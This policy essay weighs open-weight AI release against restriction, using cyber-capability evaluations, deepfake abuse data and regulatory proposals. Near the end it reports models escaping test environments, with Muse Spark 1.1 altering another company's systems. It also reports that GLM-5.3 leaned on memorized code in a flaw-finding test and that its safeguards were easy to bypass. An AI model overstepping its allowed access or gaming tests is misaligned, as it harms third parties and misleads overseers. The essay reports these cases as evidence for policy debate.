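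Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can find and repair flaws before an attack. As a precedent, their later essay cites automated testing programs, which have long found flaws at a scale no human could match and have been free to download. In the internet's early years, though, teenagers took down leading shopping sites, and worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage before software makers improved their testing and patching. This history supports the claim that people learn, but they suffered heavy losses in the process.

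The people harmed often don't learn anything they can use. A woman whose classmates make a fake sexual image of her learns nothing that would have protected her. A school that loses its records to hackers may improve its backups, but the next school they target won't unless somebody tells it. The lesson has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a software maker, a bank or a legislature. Protective incentives work best when the victim can also pay for protection, as with a company that loses money to fraudsters impersonating its executives. They work badly for poor or scattered victims. Sometimes the defender doesn't need the lesson. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a company like Facebook, with many AI researchers of its own, would probably discover a threat to its platform without help from a publication.

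Some harms happen before the public can learn to protect itself from them. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because people may not discover that a published model is dangerous until someone has misused it. In biology, attack may be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

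Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already online, and that the useful controls are on dangerous materials and equipment. Those controls work whether or not the attacker has used AI. This is a good reason to doubt that restricting weights is the best protection against a biological attack. But it does not support the argument for learning from exposure, because a government can screen DNA orders before any attack has happened. The third premise therefore fails for biology, and the case for openness there has to rest on preparation or on the lawful uses that a restriction would stop.

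### From weak models to stronger ones

Some lessons will last, such as ringing back before transferring money, which works however good the voice imitation is. Email filters, browser warnings and limits on file access were developed over decades to stop human fraudsters, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to work against AI-written fraud once companies have strengthened them.

Other lessons go out of date because they concern the faults of particular models. People who learned to recognize fake pictures by their misshapen hands, or fake emails by their clumsy grammar, may even be worse off later, because they will trust a picture with good hands or an email with good grammar. Automatic detectors can have the same problem. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news for research, removed the articles that its detector caught. The remaining fakes were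 harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

Stronger models may also bring dangers that weren't apparent in weaker ones. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks emerge unexpectedly, even for its developers. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that even if AI's effects have arrived gradually so far, that doesn't show they will follow the pattern of past technologies.

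Kapoor and Narayanan respond by appealing to resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital with tested backups is better able to recover from any attack, including one that nobody predicted. This is probably the best answer, though it supports general preparation more than practice with any particular model.

*AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical and government expertise, and specific steps such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth, which includes the open release of models, contains measures that help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent one harder to control. The paper advises governments to pursue this group "cautiously" and be ready to change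 course. Toner also limits her argument. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI that escapes human control, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

### Delay and preparation in numbers

Suppose a newly published model causes 10 units of harm in its first month, and the harm then falls by 10% each month as people learn to protect themselves. It would be 9 units in the second month, 8.1 in the third, and so on, for a total of 100 over time. The 10% has to be the net rate, after allowing for any improvement in the attackers' tools.

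Suppose a government delays publication by five months. If nobody prepares and the model stays the same, the public suffers the same 100 units of harm five months later. If defenders use the delay to reduce the first month's harm by 5% for each month of delay, that harm falls from 10 units to about 7.7. If they do nothing and better models raise it by 5% a month, it grows to about 12.8.

| Policy | First month's harm | Total harm |
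|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10.0 | 100 |
| Delay, no preparation, same model | 10.0 | 100 |
| Delay with preparation, same model | 7.7 | 77 |
| Delay, no preparation, stronger model | 12.8 | 128 |
| Delay with preparation, stronger model | 9.9 | 99 |

Opponents of restriction expect the fourth row, in which an unprepared public meets a stronger model. Toner, and Pilz and colleagues, hope for the third. In the last row, preparation almost exactly offsets the growth in danger, so the delay has almost no benefit.

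The delay also deprives lawful users of five months of use. In the third row it prevents 23 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if lawful users lose less than about 4.5 units a month. Preparation prevents more harm when people learn slowly from exposure. If the harm fell by only 5% a month, total harm without a delay would be 200 units, and the same preparation would prevent 45.

The table leaves out catastrophes. Suppose publication also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a disaster causing 100,000 units of harm, until a vaccine arrives on a date unaffected by when the model is released. The expected harm from such a disaster is 100 units a month, ten times the peak ordinary harm. A five-month delay then prevents an expected 500 units of harm even if nobody prepares.

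The value of early exposure also depends on how much of what people learn carries over to later models. Suppose that a stronger model will arrive in a year and would cause 30 units of harm in its first month and 300 in total if the public were unprepared. Publishing the weak model now causes about 72 units of harm over that year, and its monthly harm falls by 72% as people learn to protect themselves. If the whole improvement carries over, the stronger model causes about 85 units of harm, and the two models together cause about 156. If only a tenth carries over, the total is about 350. On these figures, early exposure reduces total harm only if more than a third of the improvement carries over.

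### Why two economic models disagree

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a related problem, how fast a society should adopt a technology whose harms it doesn't yet understand. In its model, many industries can adopt the technology while society learns about the risks of misuse over time. The best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. A technology that improves more quickly can call for slower adoption if its potential damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Unregulated businesses don't follow the best path, because they don't bear all of the damage.

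Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only by watching people use the technology, faster adoption is generally better, because harms come to light sooner and people can respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a product reaches the market.

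A simplified example, which is neither economist's own model, shows how the disagreement arises. A technology brings benefits of 10 a year for six years, with an even chance that it also does 30 a year of harm. Using it without knowing whether it is harmful loses 5 a year on average. If people knew, they would use it if it was harmless, gaining 10 a year, and stop if it was harmful. The table gives the expected gain over the six years if people spend the first year waiting, running a trial at a tenth of full scale, or using the technology at full scale.

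| How people learn | Wait | Small trial | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the harm within a year | 25 | 24.5 | 20 |
| Only use reveals it, and people can undo it | 0 | 24.5 | 20 |
| Only use reveals it, and the harm continues after people stop | 0 | 17 | −55 |

Waiting is the best choice when research can settle the question. If only use can settle it, people who wait never learn the answer and so never adopt. Full adoption then beats waiting by 20, but it is by far the worst choice if the harm can't be undone.

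Gans says that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so his result supports early hosted access more clearly than early publication. In his 2024 opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he opposed a pause in AI development and called for small-scale experiments to find harms "when it is still possible to limit their damage".

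But a hosted trial can't show what people would do with a model after removing its safeguards, which is what most worries supporters of restricting weights. Testers can imitate these people, as OpenAI's did before it published gpt-oss, but they can't predict how many there will be or what they will try.

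## Evidence on whether diffusion produces protection

Security researchers argued about publishing dangerous information long before anyone published model weights. Someone who finds a software flaw can report it privately to the maker, who may take months to fix it, or announce it publicly, which embarrasses the maker but also informs attackers. Economists have measured the results of both choices. The evidence on fake images and AI-assisted hacking is less clear, but it concerns AI models directly.

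### Software flaws

Making a flaw public leads software makers to fix it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws, with records from the public website SecurityFocus. It compared flaws that became public before the maker had a patch (a repair that users install) with flaws that stayed private while the maker worked on one. On any given day, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. In a hypothetical case where publicity raised the daily chance from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

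Software makers have a financial reason to patch vulnerabilities quickly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) studied 147 announcements and found that the maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average, and by more if no patch was ready.

Public disclosure can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to record intrusions. Flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or unpatched. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. This is probably because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, while many users take weeks to install it.

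*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws announced in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full announcement brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, although the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was stronger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because security staff were overstretched. That is a bad sign for a world where models can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks.

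Many researchers now compromise by setting a deadline. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch exists, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), the team counted 376 flaws it had reported under this rule between 2019 and 2021, of which vendors had fixed 351. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most vendors acted before the deadline, so a credible threat of publication seems to provide much of the pressure to fix flaws without revealing them to attackers before vendors have had time to respond.

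How far this applies to models depends on who can make the repair. A flaw report describes one problem in one product, which a single company can fix and will lose money if it doesn't. A published model is more like a free tool for finding flaws in everybody's software. Software makers still have a reason to find their own flaws before others do, but they don't receive a list of what to fix. A hosted model that finds flaws gives them the same reason.

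### Fake sexual images

Victims of fake sexual images depend on platforms, police and legislators for protection. The abuse began before today's image models. In late 2017 Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into pornography with free software. By 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 fake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

Open weights made it much easier to target a particular person with deepfakes. Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights in August 2022, and users soon began fine-tuning it on photographs of people they chose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. The targets ranged from film stars to people with small followings on social media. This part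 of the harm depends on open weights, because users have to retrain the generator.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported being victims of such imagery. Young people seem to be at greater risk. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About 6% said someone had made such an image of them, and 13% knew a victim. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces images of child abuse, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum in one month of 2023 and confirmed that nearly 3,000 of them were criminal.

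People have also done a great deal of harm with hosted services. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew about 47 million views. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a group that used Microsoft's hosted image generator, and Microsoft tightened its filters within days. Two years later, users of xAI's Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to estimates by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected.

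A hosted service can spread abuse faster than a downloadable model, but its owner can also stop the abuse. By contrast, Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

### How long the law took

The main American response was the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The case of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas whose classmate used an app to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends, partly prompted the law.

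| Event | Date | Months after Stable Diffusion's release |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate targets Elliston Berry | October 2023 | 14 |
| Senators introduce the bill | June 2024 | 22 |
| President Trump signs it | May 2025 | 33 |
| Platforms must have a removal process | May 2026 | 45 |

Legislators learned from the abuse, but only after Berry and her friends had been harmed. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures off Snapchat, which removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. People whose classmates targeted them before May 2026 had no federal right to quick removal, and many of those pictures will still be circulating.

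It is hard to say how much of the pressure for laws against fake sexual images came from open weights. Virginia had already extended its law on sexual images to cover fakes in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. The fake images of Taylor Swift, which came from a hosted tool, drew far more attention in Washington than any downloadable model. The operators of many "nudify" websites adapt an open model and sell access to it as a hosted service. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, saying the sites had received 200 million visits in six months.

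Umbach and colleagues found victims and perpetrators even in countries with specific laws, but we cannot know from a survey taken at one time how many more there would have been without those laws.

### Whether people learn to spot fakes

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 studies with about 86,000 participants. People correctly judged whether content was fake 55.5% of the time, which was not statistically different from guessing. Help such as training with feedback or advice from an AI detector raised accuracy to about 65%.

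Training helped people detect fake faces in some experiments but not others. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that untrained participants classified 48% of faces correctly, while a separate group that learned about common faults and got feedback after each answer classified 59% correctly. Gray and colleagues (2025) found that a five-minute lesson on common faults raised the share of fake faces that ordinary participants spotted from 31% to 51%, which was still no better than chance. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) gave some participants a list of tell-tale signs and found no significant improvement. Participants in that study were confident whether or not they were right.

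None of this training is much like ordinary exposure. People scrolling through social media see thousands of pictures and almost never find out which were fake, so they have little chance to learn. General warnings may backfire. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about fake videos made them more likely to disbelieve real ones without making them better at spotting fakes.

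A teacher can also run such lessons with pictures from a hosted generator, so detection training doesn't require open weights. Better detection would not have helped Berry, whose distress didn't depend on anyone believing the pictures were real.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The closest thing to a direct test is the hacking ability of AI models in 2026, because one developer restricted a capability and another published something similar a few months later. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up over earlier leading models in *Our evaluation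 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the research organization Epoch AI also judged it a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

The defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis. But at the April launch, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found so far were still unpatched. Some software makers then moved quickly. Later that month, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found.

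Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, the company writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. It therefore held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that field tests with universities and Chinese security firms uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Like Anthropic's 10,000, this is a count of flaws found. Z.ai released the weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

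The claim that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are comparable rests mainly on Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). That difference could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 achieved the most serious kind of result in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Independent measurements matter because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about it.

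In an assessment published on September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models it had evaluated, but about four months behind the leading American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

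The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use memorized code, so this may not change the ranking much, but it makes every model look better at finding new flaws than it is.

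### How far open models lag

The most careful estimate of how far open models lag, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was published in July, before GLM-5.3. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched the leading hosted models of four months earlier. The testers also used simulated corporate networks, one of which had about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months before it. The networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks.

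The lag AISI found, four to seven months, was down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Other estimates differ because they use other models and tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average in general ability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

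| Who measured | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open models in 2025 | General | about 3 |

Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. The claim that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview is therefore better supported for developing attacks than for hacking in general.

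The gap can also close suddenly. CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open model it had tested until then, at 32% on ExploitBench, which awards credit for partial progress. A few weeks later, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its improvement over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training, which outsiders would have found hard to predict. AISI warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps.

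The 143 days between the two models is almost three times Project Zero's 52-day average for repairs. But Project Zero sends modest numbers of reports, mostly to large companies, and 10,000 flaws would overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Repairs also have to reach users. Congress took 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release to pass a law, so a 143-day lag allows time for patches but not for legislation.

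Nearly all the defensive work counted so far took place while access was limited, so it is better evidence for preparing during a delay, as Toner recommends, than for learning from diffusion. But Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic gave defenders a head start partly because open models were expected to catch up. That expectation worked somewhat like Project Zero's deadline, though without a known date.

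Publication also helps defenders whom neither Anthropic nor Z.ai selected, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July showed. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too, although they found its safeguards easy to bypass. Nobody appears to have counted the flaws such defenders have fixed with it.

### The South Korean breaches

The breaches at South Korean banks and lenders came to light on September 30, less than five weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions.

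The largest breach was at a small lender, Yegaram Savings Bank, which disclosed that it affected about 40,000 customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Shinhan Bank lost data on 25,727 customers, KB Kookmin Bank on 119 and Hana Bank on 89. The stolen records included loan applications and credit limits. A fraudster could quote these details on the phone to sound like the bank, even after customers changed their passwords.

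Even the large banks were slow to detect the intrusion. Shinhan took more than 15 hours, Hana nearly 42 and KB Kookmin nearly 68. By then the warnings about Mythos Preview were almost six months old. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, describes intense scrutiny of the sector's security after the attacks.

The Financial Services Commission responded quickly, holding an emergency meeting on October 4. The supervisory agency sent about 500 firms the internet addresses found in several of the attacks and gave them until October 8 to check their systems and report back. Welcome Savings Bank had found a leak of up to 2,200 corporate customers' records in its own review the day before the meeting. This is good evidence that visible losses create pressure to defend, and that firms can learn quickly from one another's losses.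 It is too early to tell whether the defences improved. Officials blamed weak authentication and firms' habit of keeping too much data, which the firms could have corrected years earlier without learning anything from AI.

The role of open weights is less certain. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that police were still investigating and that authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked the attacker to the Chinese tool ARTEX and to several language models. The models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are open-weight, and xAI's Grok 4.6, which is hosted. DeepSeek also sells access to its own models, so the attacker may not have downloaded any weights.

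If the DeepSeek model did most of the work in the attack, as the House committees' account suggests, the attacker relied on a small, cheap model rather than the strongest one available. AISI's testers found that even DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro did not get as far through a simulated network as a second-tier hosted model released seven months earlier. But a full run cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A poorly defended lender may therefore be at risk from cheap models well before open models catch up with the best hosted ones, and the lag estimates above would be little help in anticipating that risk.

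## Restrictions designed to cost less

If a cheap open model can already help someone break into a poorly defended lender, a government may want to act before the police have worked out exactly what happened. Without banning open weights, it could delay their publication, block only the models that fail a test, press developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or help safer open models win customers from riskier ones. These measures generally have smaller drawbacks than a ban, but most also provide less protection.

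### How OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. The pauses gave outsiders time to study each version, and OpenAI let four research organizations examine the largest one before releasing it publicly.

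OpenAI described the findings in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

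The credibility scores are a good argument for staged release. They showed that the last version was only slightly more convincing than one already public, so OpenAI had little reason to keep withholding it. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth misusing. The two Brown students had also published their copy of the full model in August, so the rest of the delay denied the public very little.

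Competitors' releases shorten the effect of delays in the same way today. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

A rule that delays every release costs lawful users more than a single delay because the loss recurs each year. Suppose lawful use of open models is worth $10 billion a year, and a model six months out of date gives its users 90% of the value of a current one. One six-month delay then costs $0.5 billion, while a permanent rule keeps users six months behind and costs $1 billion a year. Each delay gives defenders six months to prepare, but only if no foreign developer publishes an equal model first. Open models trail the best hosted ones at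 hacking by four to seven months on the British estimate, so the later part of the delay would often give no protection.

### Older models on a schedule

A government could also use a schedule to get more weights published. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, proposed a trade with the leading American labs. The labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate against security threats such as Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Labs that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations.

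The institute, a think tank that favours free markets, attributes much of the Chinese lead to the unpredictability of American releases. American companies publish open models as one-off events, so a start-up can't count on the next one. The leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A rival that holds the weights can generate as much training material as it likes, and no provider can close its account. An older model would reveal less to rivals, but it would also attract fewer users.

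The Manhattan Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the labs' intellectual property. That range may often be empty, because a model that beats the best Chinese open model would, almost by definition, give attackers new capabilities. A model that only equals it would pass a test of marginal risk and might still win users on reliability or trust.

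The trade also has to be worth more to a lab than the sales it would lose. If a lab earns $2 billion a year from customers who are content with last year's model, publishing that model would put most of the money at risk, and the lab could decline the antitrust protection. Unless Congress wrote the terms to prevent it, a lab whose models kept failing the evaluations would get the protection and publish nothing.

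American developers could remove part of the Chinese advantage without a schedule, by loosening the licences on models they have already published. The institute reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, compared with 29% of American ones.

### What a size limit misses

Regulators like limits on size or training computation because they can check them without running the model. For an ordinary language model, training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,200 of the 10^26 threshold in the American and Chinese export rules. A model that size can write fraudulent emails, and the image generators people use to make fake nudes are even smaller.

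Specialized models show the same problem. Evo 2, an open model of DNA from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The same formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a forty-fifth of the limit. President Biden's 2023 order set a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that limit even though its training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A separate limit for biology is better than one limit for everything, but it still doesn't measure what a model has learned.

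A limit on parameters also does not account for improvement after the main training, which is how GLM-5.3 became better than GLM-5.2 at hacking. China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters would cover a model the size of Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which is much smaller yet better at hacking and could be covered only by the other criteria.

Size is still a rough guide to capability. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, compares the ten text generators most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025. Some were about 400 times larger than others, and the larger ones were often more capable. A size limit could therefore determine which models should be tested, as long as it does not replace the test.

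### Restricting only the models that fail

A capability threshold restricts models according to what they can do. Regulators choose a dangerous ability, such as attacking a corporate network, and a test score that triggers the restriction. Testers then try to get the model to reach that score. For open-weight models, they have to test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because attackers will have that version within days of release.

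Blocking only the models that fail a safety test would spare most lawful users. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 36 dangerous models and 48 harmless ones. More than half of the blocked models are harmless, but the other 912 harmless models stay available, whereas a ban would have removed them. The four dangerous models that pass may cause most of the remaining damage, particularly if attackers seek them out.

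Tests have errors that a regulator can't easily measure. Testers who lack time or skill will underrate a model, and attackers with months to work on it will find what the testers missed. Tests can also overrate a model that has memorized the answers, as happened when Irregular tested GLM-5.3.

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on a comparison, concluding that the model was no more dangerous than others already available. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models appear, and that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight. They are right about the oversight, but a fixed standard would keep blocking American models after foreign ones had passed the same level, with no gain in protection. A regulator could update its standard based on published evidence, which would at least let others dispute the change.

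The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would base companies' duties on what AI systems can do, without banning anything. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviewers, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Companies that only use other firms' models would have the lightest duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill together. In November, Trahan was reworking it and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

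### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, and anyone with the weights can undo it cheaply. A developer could instead prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on information about biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms and kept every document that contained none. A second program checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text.

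The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on biological text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it, roughly the length of 3,000 books. An attacker would have to collect that much relevant text and pay to train on it.

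When the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so an attacker who gives the model a search tool can get around part of the protection. The ability to use supplied information also makes filtering less of a burden on lawful users. A virologist can give the model a paper and ask about it, although she'll get worse answers when she asks without supplying a source. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer among several. They tested small models, and their multiple-choice questions are only an indirect measure of the ability to make a weapon.

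Data filtering may remain effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects than removing documents, and filtering worked better as models grew. The largest filtered model had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

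Results for biological models are less encouraging. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, a kind its developers had left out of its training data. The altered model became better at predicting viruses that were in neither set of training data, but it only partly recovered the missing ability. On one test of recognizing mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity, it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

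Hacking is harder to filter out, because finding and repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. A model without this knowledge would be poor at programming, and its developer would lose customers. Filtering is most promising where the dangerous knowledge is narrow and few lawful users need it, which fits biology much better than software. Filtering also can't be added to a published model, and no government can make a foreign developer adopt it.

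### Applying the government's review to open weights

The federal review that the White House agreed in August covers only closed models. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this makes no sense. He calls banning open models a "terrible idea", but thinks publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from reducing the model's risks.

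His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, the testing firm's misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently take it out of the review under the August framework. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

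These accidents weaken the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will strip its safeguards. Most businesses run the model as it comes, so a review that found the model tends to leave its test environment would protect them and others. MacCarthy also replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, but this argument is weaker because the provider of a hosted model can step in.

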